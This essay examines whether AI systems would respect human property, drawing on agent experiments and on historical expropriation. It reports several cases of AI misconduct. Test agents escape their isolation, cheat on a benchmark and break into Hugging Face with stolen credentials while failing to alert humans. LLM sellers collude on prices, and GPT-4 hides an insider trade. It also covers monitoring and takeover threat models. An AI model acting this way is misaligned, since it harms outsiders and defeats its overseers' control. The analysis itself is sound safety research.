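The company kept the savings, so none of these agents was stealing for itself. They behaved more like overeager employees than like AI systems that wanted property. They were fairly open about it, and mentioned the regulation in 96% of about 6,700 violations. Many corrected themselves when someone asked them to double-check. In an older experiment that Okamoto and colleagues cite, GPT-4 behaved worse. Under pressure from a manager, it made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasons.

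Fines that a company pays are also weak evidence of what would deter an AI system with its own goals. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that such a system's motives might differ markedly from those of people and companies.

### Sellers that don't undercut

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each one expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) looked for it in a simulated market with four sellers, each run by a language model told to maximise long-run profit. The sellers couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation or undercutting.

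Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would bring the price to 1.33, while a single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. At that higher price each firm earns 0.20 a round, but one that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave the others with 0.08. To keep prices high, every seller has to pass up that gain. Lee measures how far they manage it as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

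Over 20 runs of 200 rounds, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79%, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 72% and four DeepSeek agents scored 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 Nano gained nothing, but only because they raised prices above what a monopolist would charge and lost customers.

Copies of one model might keep prices high just because they respond alike, so Lee also mixed models from different developers. On average, mixing made no significant difference to collusion. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average market of copies. Rival developers may train their models on much the same text, so even these sellers may not be fully independent.

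*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found collusion easier to break. Its sellers mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the "patient" ones had instructions to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants profit now | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
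| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A market with thousands of AI sellers would probably be more like the last row than the first, though some industries will always have few sellers.

The way a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices well above cost. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. High prices therefore don't seem to come from a fixed tendency of AI systems to side with one another.

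AI agents can collude more blatantly when they can communicate. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that could message each other did so to raise prices together, without being told to cooperate. In one case they agreed from the start to fix prices.

*Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets with two AI sellers. Lee reports that telling the sellers not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The sellers seem to have obeyed the rule only when it was enforced. But the researchers built the enforcement system, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI agents would have set one up themselves.

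These markets are also a poor model of AI systems uniting against people. A formula stands in for the customers, and a high price would hurt an AI buyer as much as a human one. If a few AI companies fixed the price of chips, for example, every other AI company would pay more. To exclude people from property, AI systems would have to treat human owners differently from AI owners, and pricing experiments don't test whether they would.

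Lee's sellers weren't very good at policing one another either. In mixed markets, the Gemini agents kept the price up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which undercut them slightly. Once prices had settled, the Gemini agents responded to only about one in five new undercuts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a far larger scale without anyone having planned it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

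The most detailed account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI says in its technical report that an internal research model it never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

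The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

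METR used AI tools to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons: 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 66 showed a broader interest in getting login credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These agents wanted to pass a test, not to own anything, but many still collected access to other people's computers because it might be useful later.

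OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which may have taught them to do so. It also found that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

The agents were surprisingly generous to one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some risked their own chance of passing by running experiments that others could learn from, occasionally after a lot of pressure. Agents rarely made explicit deals to exchange help.

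### Who objected?

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

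In one case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

Most of the rules the agents made for themselves protected the group's own work. An agent could claim a job, put a hold on changes to shared files or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages so others could check who sent them. The system often worked, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan.

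The agents were therefore developing rules for dealing with one another while they broke into an outsider's computers. MIRI's farmer similarly takes his hen's eggs but deals honestly with his neighbours. The comparison is loose, because the agents' rules served a joint project that lasted a few days, and the agents chose Hugging Face for its files, not because people owned it.

METR also searched about 1,300 records for agents that thought about alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but only on the agents' own message board. The lack of an obvious person to tell may partly explain this, but agents that had got onto the internet didn't look for one.

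People at OpenAI were slow to react as well. A monitoring tool raised an alarm about earlier activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

OpenAI's later tests are more encouraging. When it used the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI also tried a separate AI reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are preliminary and come from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe. They suggest that AI systems can police one another when people assign them to do so, but in the multipolar scenario people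 would no longer be the ones assigning that work.

METR's findings have limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the reading, and METR warns that its AI tools were often unreliable. METR also could not question the main research model. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR and could remove confidential details, though METR says it has noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

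### Copies may fail together

The 700 attackers ran on only two models. If each had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so is less than one in a thousand. Either the agents were far less likely than that to report anything, or their decisions weren't independent. Copies with the same training, reading the same messages, could easily all decide the same way.

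The idea that AI systems might police one another would be weaker if most of the economy ran on copies of a few models. Among many independent systems, even a few honest ones could raise the alarm, but if the systems were copies, there might be no honest ones. Filan's estimate of a 92% chance that at least one of 500 systems would try to steal also assumed independent decisions. If the systems were copies, a theft might be less likely, but more of them would probably join in when it happened.

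Assadi's general strike by weaker AI systems has a similar problem. The weaker systems would have to see their interests as separate from those of the strongest ones, but the agents in July gave up their own chances in order to help their peers. Models from rival developers might guard against one another better, although Lee's experiments suggest that different training alone isn't enough.

Present agents also have very little to lose. Assadi's argument is about AI systems that expect to own property for years and worry about keeping it. But the purchasing assistant will never spend the $2,400 it saves, and most agents in the July test stopped for good when their run ended. Agents with savings might uphold the rules more carefully, or they might be more tempted to steal.

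A more relevant experiment would give models from several developers money to keep and invest for months. Some accounts would belong to people who did no work, and the agents would decide how to enforce the rules. Assadi's argument would look much weaker if the agents protected one another's accounts but emptied the human ones. It would look stronger if they protected the human accounts even when offered a share of the money, unless they behaved well only because they suspected a test.

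## What happened when weaker human groups held what stronger ones wanted?

No one has yet tested how AI agents with their own money would treat people who can't earn any, but history shows how stronger human groups have treated weaker ones that held something they wanted. The proponent of the multipolar scenario had the impression that this usually went badly for the weaker group.

### Conquest and what came after it

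In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) pointed out that small groups of Europeans conquered huge empires while fighting one another. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. His expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him. In 1521 he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who says he is no historian, concluded that AI systems could conquer the world "even while competing fiercely with each other".

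The Aztecs were destroyed even though the Spaniards quarrelled among themselves, partly because the local states were quarrelling too. This is a reason to doubt that rivalry among AI systems will keep people safe.

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. He believes total expropriation was rare, and often a mistake when it happened. Kokotajlo asks whether a divided force can win, while Assadi asks what the winners do with the losers' property, so they could both be right. Assadi's question matters more here because the multipolar scenario could arise without a war of conquest.

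The table puts the same four questions to six cases.

| Weaker group | Gap in power | Did the stronger side want their labour? | One legal order beforehand? | What became of their land and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians, from 1803 | Enormous | Hardly | No | Lost all their land, and most died |
| Cherokee, to 1839 | Large | No | Treaties between separate governments | Lost their land in the east, and thousands died |
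| Scottish Highland tenants, about 1760–1886 | Large | For a while | Yes | Many lost their farms and moved away |
| Nahuas of central Mexico, from 1519 | Moderate at first | Yes | No | Most died, but some nobles and towns kept land |
| Indian princes under Britain | Large | Yes, as local rulers | Treaties | Most kept their thrones until the British left |
| Farmers of northern China under the Mongols | Large | Yes, as taxpayers | No | Very many died, but survivors kept farming |

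### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. When the British settled there in 1803, the Aboriginal population was 6,000–8,000 according to Relli's *Colonialism in Tasmania, Australia (What You Should Know)* (2025), while the National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* gives an estimate of as many as 15,000. By about 1818 fewer than 2,000 Aboriginal people were left. Colonists later moved nearly a million sheep onto their best hunting grounds. Sealers abducted women and children to work for them, but the colony as a whole had little use for Aboriginal labour.

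Most of the Aboriginal Tasmanians who died were probably not killed directly. Green Left's *Tasmania's Black War* attributes most deaths to disease, internal fighting and the chaos that colonists brought. It finds evidence of only 306 specific killings between 1824 and 1831, though the true number may have been about twice that. Violence mattered much more in the east, where the war took place. A historian cited in So That We Remember's *December Fourteen* estimates that colonists killed about 600 of the 1,000 Aboriginal people living there when the war began.

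British law gave Aboriginal people little protection. The governor, George Arthur, at first sent captured fighters to court as criminals. In 1828 he declared martial law and removed their legal protection altogether. Colonists seldom faced proper punishment for crimes that Aboriginal people hanged for.

The survivors could still do a lot of damage. In 1830 Arthur sent more than 2,200 men across the settled districts in a human chain to drive them out. According to the National Museum of Australia, this cost over £30,000, about half the colony's revenue that year, when probably fewer than 300 Aboriginal people remained there. That is more than £100 for each person the colony was trying to remove. According to the colony's records, the men captured two people and killed two.

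George Augustus Robinson, the colony's agent, negotiated with the Tasmanians, although Assadi writes that this was impossible because they had no authorities to negotiate with. The Tasmanian Government's *Pathway to Truth-Telling and Treaty* (2021) records a promise, or treaty, that Robinson made with the leader Mannalargenna in August 1831, and further promises to other groups before he brought them to meet the governor. The Tasmanians had enough leverage to get these promises but no way to make the colony keep them. By the time a petition to Queen Victoria called for the agreements to be honoured in 1846, the colony had exiled the survivors to an island, where most died within a few years.

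The place of exile was Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. In his AXRP interview, Assadi mistakenly said it was Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic. He also called the Tasmanians "basically extinct", apart from one small mixed population descended from seal hunters and Aboriginal women. But the Australian Bureau of Statistics counted 30,186 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Tasmania in 2021. Some of the growth in that number is disputed. The Examiner quotes Michael Mansell, chairman of the Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania, who thinks many of the newcomers are poor white people in search of an identity. But the community is real, and Miller's *Telling Places in Country* traces its ancestry mainly to the islands of Bass Strait.

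The story that Aboriginal Tasmanians were extinct also affected property. In a 1983 court case, the state government argued that a cave could have no special significance for them because they no longer existed. The state has since returned some land, including more than 40,000 hectares on Cape Barren Island under a 2005 law.

### The Cherokee

Unlike the Tasmanians, the Cherokee had treaties with the United States decades before they lost their land. These recognised their territory from 1785, and a 1791 treaty guaranteed the land they had not given up. Many Cherokee took up the kind of farming the government recommended. In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a constitution modelled on the American one.

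Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land, especially after prospectors found gold there. The state extended its laws over Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling and began giving away Cherokee land by lottery that year, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small group with no authority from the Cherokee government signed away all the remaining land in the east for $5 million. Soldiers began rounding up Cherokees in 1838. About 16,000 had to go west, and a common estimate is that 4,000 died.

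Assadi argues that Jackson's treatment of the Cherokee was not in America's interest. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the Cherokee to farm more intensively, so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could take the rest. Jackson's broken promises made other tribes less willing to negotiate and the later wars more costly.

The contrast between the two presidents is weaker than Assadi suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia to buy out Indian claims within the state. In 1803 he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt, because they would then give up land to pay it. Assadi himself told AXRP that Jefferson had a "semi-coerced sale" in mind.

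Indian removal may well have left the country as a whole worse off. But a Georgian who won a farm in the lottery kept it, while the army and settlers further west suffered most of the losses in the later wars. A group of AI systems acting on its own would have the same incentive to rob people, because it would keep what it took while others suffered most of the consequences.

White landowners in Georgia also don't seem to have worried that they would be next. They could see that the state was taking land from Indians, and their own titles were as good as before. The distrust Assadi describes spread among other tribes, who had good reason to expect the same treatment. If AI systems similarly treated people as a separate group, stealing from some people might frighten only other people, rather than other AI systems.

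### Sheep and tenants in the Highlands

Highland tenants lived under the same law as the landlords who evicted them, but it favoured the landlords. Many families believed that generations on the land gave them a right to stay, but the courts recognised only the landlord's title, and most small tenants had no long lease.

Suppose twenty families rent a valley for £3 a year each, and a sheep farmer offers £200 a year for all of it. The landlord would gain £140 a year by evicting the families, and the sheep farmer would need only a couple of shepherds. These figures are invented, but sheep farmers could often pay far more than the existing tenants. Between 1807 and 1821, the managers of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people out of inland valleys, many of them to small plots on the coast.

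For a time, landlords on some estates wanted people to stay. During the wars with France, they made large profits from kelp, a seaweed ash used to make soap and glass. Kelp took a lot of labour to produce, so they supported a law of 1803 that made it more expensive to emigrate. After the wars the price of kelp collapsed, and many landlords then paid for their tenants to leave or forced them out.

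Assadi attributes much of the worst expropriation in history to racism and other motives that an AI system might not have. This explanation has some merit for the Cherokee, but the prospect of higher rent was often reason enough for Highland landlords to evict their tenants.

### Where the weaker side kept something

The Spanish in Mexico were few and needed people who could govern, farm and pay tribute. Assadi says they gave the Aztec royal family Spanish noble rank because this made the country easier to run. Cortés granted Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the town of Tacuba and its tribute.

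Tlaxcala, a Nahua state that had supplied much of Cortés's army, did better than most. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties, while Assadi says Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. Both are partly right, because Tlaxcala lost its independence and had to pay tribute but kept its own council and much of its land. Other Nahuas fared much worse. Epidemics, together with war and forced labour, killed most of the people of central Mexico within a century, and Spaniards took over a lot of the land left empty.

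In northern China, some members of the Mongol court reportedly wanted to clear out the farmers and turn their fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, said that taxing the farmers instead would raise 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and 400,000 measures of grain a year. The ruler, Ögedei, let him try, and the revenue persuaded him. Chucai was a Khitan who had served the dynasty the Mongols were fighting, and the story comes from his biography in the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty. Assadi mistakenly told AXRP that Chucai was a Mongol nobleman and that the story comes from *The Secret History of the Mongols*.

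Officials registered about eight million households in the north in the early 1200s but fewer than two million in the 1230s. They missed many people in the second count, but war and famine had clearly killed millions by then, including a great many farmers. Chucai's argument saved the survivors because they could pay more in tax than the land was worth as pasture.

The Indian princes offer the best support for Assadi. Britain left about two-fifths of India under local rulers, who kept order cheaply. But in the decade before the great rebellion of 1857, the East India Company annexed several states, including Jhansi and Awadh, and resentment over this helped to cause the rebellion. Although Britain was much stronger than the princes, it suffered heavy losses and went back to its earlier policy. It promised to respect the remaining princes' territories, and largely did.

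The princes' fate after independence is less reassuring. Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, the year Indian troops took over Hyderabad. By then, most of the princes had handed their states to India in return for yearly payments, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed. This left them with a legal claim on a government that no longer needed them. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971, and there was no general collapse of trust in property, since few other owners had reason to think they would be next.

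### What the survivors had

The groups that kept something were all useful to the people who had beaten them. Chinese farmers paid taxes, Nahua nobles and Indian princes knew how to govern their own people, and Tlaxcala supplied soldiers. How far they lagged behind the stronger group seems to have mattered less. The Mongols could probably have cleared northern China of its farmers, and the Cherokee lost their land even after adopting much of what Americans recommended.

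People in the multipolar scenario would lack most of this. Their work would be worth almost nothing, and AI systems wouldn't need them as interpreters or tax collectors. They might still pay taxes out of their dividends, but this would protect them less than it protected the Chinese farmers, because the Mongols lost a farmer's harvest when they killed him, while AI systems that took a shareholder's shares would lose nothing she produced.

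Early on, people could still be useful allies. An AI company in a dispute with its rivals might want human voters or shareholders on its side, as Cortés wanted the Tlaxcalans on his. This would help people only while their votes and shares still had influence.

So the proponent's impression was roughly right about groups whose labour nobody wanted. Assadi is also right that the winners rarely took everything, but a Highland family that lost its farm might keep its furniture and a few animals and still have nothing to live on. The six cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often each outcome occurred.

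### What people would have that the losers lacked

People would start with one big advantage, because they write the laws that AI systems would inherit. Aboriginal Tasmanians, by contrast, had no say in British law, and the Cherokee had no vote in Georgia, although they wrote their own constitution.

The later history of the Scottish Highlands shows how much political influence can matter. The British Parliament gave many small tenants the vote in 1884, after several years of rent strikes and clashes with police. In 1886 it protected these tenants, known as crofters, from eviction as long as they paid a fair rent. The law did little for the families whom landlords had evicted decades earlier. India's princes also helped negotiate the guarantees in the country's constitution, but they couldn't stop the Indian Parliament from amending it.

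Assadi gives two reasons why the future needn't look like Tasmania. People and AI systems would share a legal order from the beginning, and the gap between them would start out much smaller. He accepts that the gap may eventually become just as large, but expects AI systems to have relied on the same property laws as people for a long time by then.

A case from New Zealand gives this some support. When the New Zealand Company founded the Nelson settlement in the 1840s, it promised the Māori owners a tenth of the settlement's land. The owners' descendants spent 17 years in court. Te Ao Māori News' *‘Determination & perseverance’* (2026) reports that a bill to return about 3,000 hectares and pay $420 million in compensation passed its first reading in June 2026. Kerensa Johnston, one of the descendants' trustees, said they had simply asked the courts to apply property law to them as to anyone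 else. The government had good reason to listen, because other owners rely on the same law.

The owners still waited more than 180 years. They also won in a country where Māori vote and sit in Parliament, and where the judges were human. The Highland tenants and the Indian princes also lived under the same legal system as the people who dispossessed them. Unlike people who own shares and houses, the tenants had no title to the land. The princes had a constitutional right to their payments, but that right lasted 21 years.

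## What could protect people who have nothing to trade?

India's princes had nothing left to bargain with after they handed over their states, and a constitutional promise protected their income for only 21 years. People in the multipolar scenario would need protection that lasted much longer. The scenario's proponent suggested two possibilities. AI systems might be partly aligned and so care about people a little, or people might set up laws strong enough to last even though all the AI systems would prefer different ones.

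### How little would it cost to spare people?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them, however much the rest of the universe had to offer. He wrote that such an AI could get energy from both the Sun and the Earth's plants and animals, and would burn the plants and animals as long as they held more energy than it took to collect them. He added that people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might build another, and that killing them would be easier than guarding against this.

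The point about a second superintelligence matters less in a multipolar world, where every AI system already has powerful rivals. A commenter also thought that several superintelligent police officers could guard each person without using much energy compared with the person's own body.

Paul Christiano replied under the post that Soares should have put numbers on his argument. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people already spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment. If AI systems cared about people even that much, they would let people live.

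In Christiano's estimate, the main drawback for an AI of sparing people is delay. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. A month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, so the delay would matter very little to a patient AI.

But the fractions would be this small only in an economy that had spread far beyond the Earth. Cropland covers about a tenth of the world's land. While AI systems were still confined to Earth, leaving people their farms could mean giving up a noticeable share of their resources, and systems that cared only enough to give up a billionth wouldn't do it. In a slow takeoff, they might be confined to Earth for decades.

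War would also make delay dangerous. Suppose two rival AI systems can each double their factories every month. If one spends a week avoiding damage to farmland, it ends up with about 15% less capacity than the other and could lose the war. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

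Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. In the multipolar scenario, no AI quickly gains that advantage. Anyone who accepts this scenario should therefore worry less about AI systems killing people for a tiny gain and more about people being in the way when AI systems fight each other.

### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

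In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes some people's expectation that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. He calculated how much energy an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose by letting sunlight reach the Earth.

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight reaches it, the light has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 billion metres. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

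π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10.

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky puts the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, at $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77.

Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He has enough money for about two billion purchases of that size, and there are far more things than that he could buy. An AI that left a gap in its collectors would likewise have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, so it would leave the gap only if it wanted something the gap provided.

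If an AI did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because people need so little of the Sun's energy. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes much more energy, but still only part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that keeping people alive would take few resources, but that it would depend on whether AI systems wanted to do it. They disagree about how likely AI systems are to want this. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, while Christiano thinks a little concern could easily arise by accident.

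In a world of many AI systems, an unambitious one might not bother to surround the Sun, but a few ambitious ones would be enough to use up the sunlight. Among people, too, some stop working after they earn their first million, but others go on to build enormous companies. Yudkowsky argues that a company whose AI ran off into the woods with one solar panel would call it a failure and build another AI.

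Having many systems could also help. Suppose 1,000 AI systems own equal shares of the Sun's output, and only one of them cares about people. That system could buy the sunlight that reaches Earth for less than a two-millionth of what it owns, if the others sold at the ordinary price. They might charge much more once they noticed how much it wanted that sunlight.

### What would a little concern be for?

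Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like people, but he expects it to build an improved version rather than keep the originals. He compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and then change it to suit their own tastes, for example by trying to end the suffering of wild animals. People also love dogs, but have bred some of them into shapes that make it hard for them to breathe.

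In another exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that helping someone isn't so easy to get wrong. If people tried to help a weaker species and its members hated the plan, he said, most people would ask those members what they wanted and try something else. He also thought there was at least as much reason to expect slight kindness from AI systems as from humans, since AI systems learn from human writing and their training rewards them for seeming kind.

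Soares replied that people don't have very consistent wishes. An AI might grant one wish after another, with people agreeing each time, and produce an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The discussion made him slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and reshape them instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a small example of how narrow concern can be. They had qualms about manipulating a dataset's owner but not about intruding on people's property.

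An AI that cares whether people survive might not care about their freedom or income. It could meet a small obligation to humanity by keeping a few thousand healthy people in a pleasant reserve. Someone who wants to own a house and vote would need AI systems that cared about those things in particular, or laws that made the systems act as if they did.

### Making a promise last

People have a lot of leverage today because companies and governments still need them. To be safe later, they would have to use that leverage to secure protections that last after it is gone. This is a commitment problem, because the stronger side can promise anything now but has no reason to keep its promises once nobody can punish it for breaking them.

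Imagine harbour pilots who know that ships will steer themselves in five years. By threatening to strike, each pilot could get one of three things:

- £10,000 a year in extra pay until the ships change over, or £50,000 altogether
- £40,000 now, in a pension fund that the port can't touch
- a promise of £5,000 a year for 20 years, or £100,000 altogether

The promise is worth only £25,000 if the port stops paying as soon as it no longer needs pilots, even though it looks like the best option on paper. The pension fund is safer because courts outside the port protect it. In the multipolar scenario, AI systems also run the courts, the banks and the police, so there is no outside institution to protect the fund.

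Even a small chance of failure each year adds up over many years. The table assumes the chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others.

| Chance of failing in any year | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | practically zero |

Even a protection that is very stable by human standards could fail within a few generations. AI systems that think much faster than people might also bring about a century of political change in a few years.

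A promise lasts longer if the stronger side doesn't want to break it, or if breaking it would hurt someone who can fight back. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade gives AI systems a reason to keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Other proposals would build the promise into the AI systems themselves, or into who owns property and who makes decisions.

### AI systems that refuse to break the law

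*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even when obeying would benefit the agents' owners. The idea comes from the law on human agents. If a factory manager tells a driver to dump solvent in a river, the driver has a duty to refuse. The law developed on the assumption that agents have such duties. Without them, employers could profit from crimes while others bore the harm.

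If this worked, it would remove one of the scenario's main assumptions, that AI systems obey the law only when others force them to. The retired teacher with shares in a data centre would get her dividends because the AI running the company wouldn't consider withholding money she was legally owed. AI judges and police built the same way would enforce her claim against any company that tried to withhold it.

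Each system would be the first to enforce the law on itself, so the protection depends on training that lasts. People would have to check that a system really follows the law and isn't just behaving well until it can safely stop. The systems would then have to make sure that any systems they build follow the law too. The evidence from current models is mixed. In the toner-cartridge experiment, most models obeyed a plain legal requirement, but every model tested often ignored a vaguer one under time pressure.

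Buyers may not insist on law-following systems either. An early prediction was that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* observes that society hasn't rejected them. A purchasing agent that ignores a costly rule saves its owner money, so governments would probably have to mandate law-following, and someone would have to inspect the systems.

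Even perfectly obedient AI systems would be a weak protection if the law changed. If owners who had never worked faced a new tax, the systems would collect it as reliably as they had paid those owners their dividends. Whoever controlled the legislature could pass the tax properly, without anyone breaking a rule.

Existing laws may also fail to cover this kind of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts that are harmless when a person does them become damaging when AI systems do them much faster or in far greater numbers. For example, many sophisticated agents could learn to get around rules that stop human traders from manipulating markets. Other laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI. If a million agents each made the teacher's company slightly less profitable, she could lose her income without anyone committing a crime.

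AI systems that follow the law would therefore protect people best if the laws were hard to change. A constitution could require a vote of human citizens before anyone changed their property rights, and law-following AI systems would refuse to act on a change made without that vote.

### A public share of AI companies

A government could buy or demand shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to everyone. Its stake wouldn't have to be large if the economy grew enough. In an economy a hundred times the size of today's, 0.8% of yearly income would give eight billion people about $10,000 each per year, though this wouldn't buy much land if land had become very expensive.

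The fund would need protection from the start against dilution, which happens when companies issue new shares. Suppose it owns 200 of a company's 1,000 shares, and the company gives 100 new ones to the AI systems that manage it. The fund's stake falls from 20% to about 18%. A rule that entitled the fund to 25 new shares would keep its stake at 20%. Such a rule would prevent the gradual dilution that ordinary shareholders face, but only in the companies it covered. If new firms could avoid it by registering elsewhere, the fund might end up with a fifth of an industry that had become unimportant.

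A company could also keep its profits and pay no dividend. The law might instead give the fund a percentage of sales, since sales are harder to hide than profits. AI companies could then try to barter with one another or merge with their suppliers to leave fewer sales to count. Auditors could catch this, but in the scenario the auditors would be AI systems too.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that even if the fund always paid, the government could gain leverage over citizens who live on its payments. A protester who could lose her only income is less free to protest than one with a job. Giving every person a share in their own name, which officials couldn't cancel and nobody could buy, would reduce this danger as long as the courts still worked.

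The fund's biggest advantage may be political. People who own nothing else would rely on the same property laws as rich shareholders, so taking their income would mean attacking the property of a very large owner. If the AI systems owned shares in the same companies, they would also find it harder to cancel people's claims without weakening their own.

### Votes and offices that only people can hold

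The law could reserve voting, seats in parliament and senior judgeships for humans. AI systems would still carry out their decisions, so the protection would depend on AI officials obeying human ones and on AI police arresting any AI officials who didn't.

Human judges would soon have too much to read. If companies run by AI brought 10,000 cases a day to a court with ten judges, each working eight hours, the judges would have about 29 seconds per case. They would sign whatever an AI clerk put in front of them, so the AI would in effect decide the cases. Reserving a few important decisions for people would be more realistic than requiring a human signature on everything.

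Politicians would have similar trouble. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Even if people held every seat in parliament, they might not understand what they were voting for. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, and building AI delegates that faithfully represent a person's interests and can keep up with the other systems.

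An AI delegate could read a 10,000-page tax bill overnight and warn the teacher that page 6,212 would halve her income. But if nobody can tell honest AI advisers from dishonest ones, she couldn't know whether to trust the delegate either. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough by itself, since it would leave the state more exposed to whatever had changed voters' minds.

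### Land that AI systems can't buy

Governments could reserve land, water and energy for people and forbid any other use. Unlike money, reserved land can't be eroded by inflation or diluted through accounting, and people who can grow food on it don't have to outbid data centre operators. It is also fairly easy to see when someone breaks the rule, for example by building a solar farm on reserved land.

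In the scenario, a force of AI systems would still have to remove the solar farm and give up whatever they could have earned from the land. The Cherokee lost their territory even though treaties guaranteed it.

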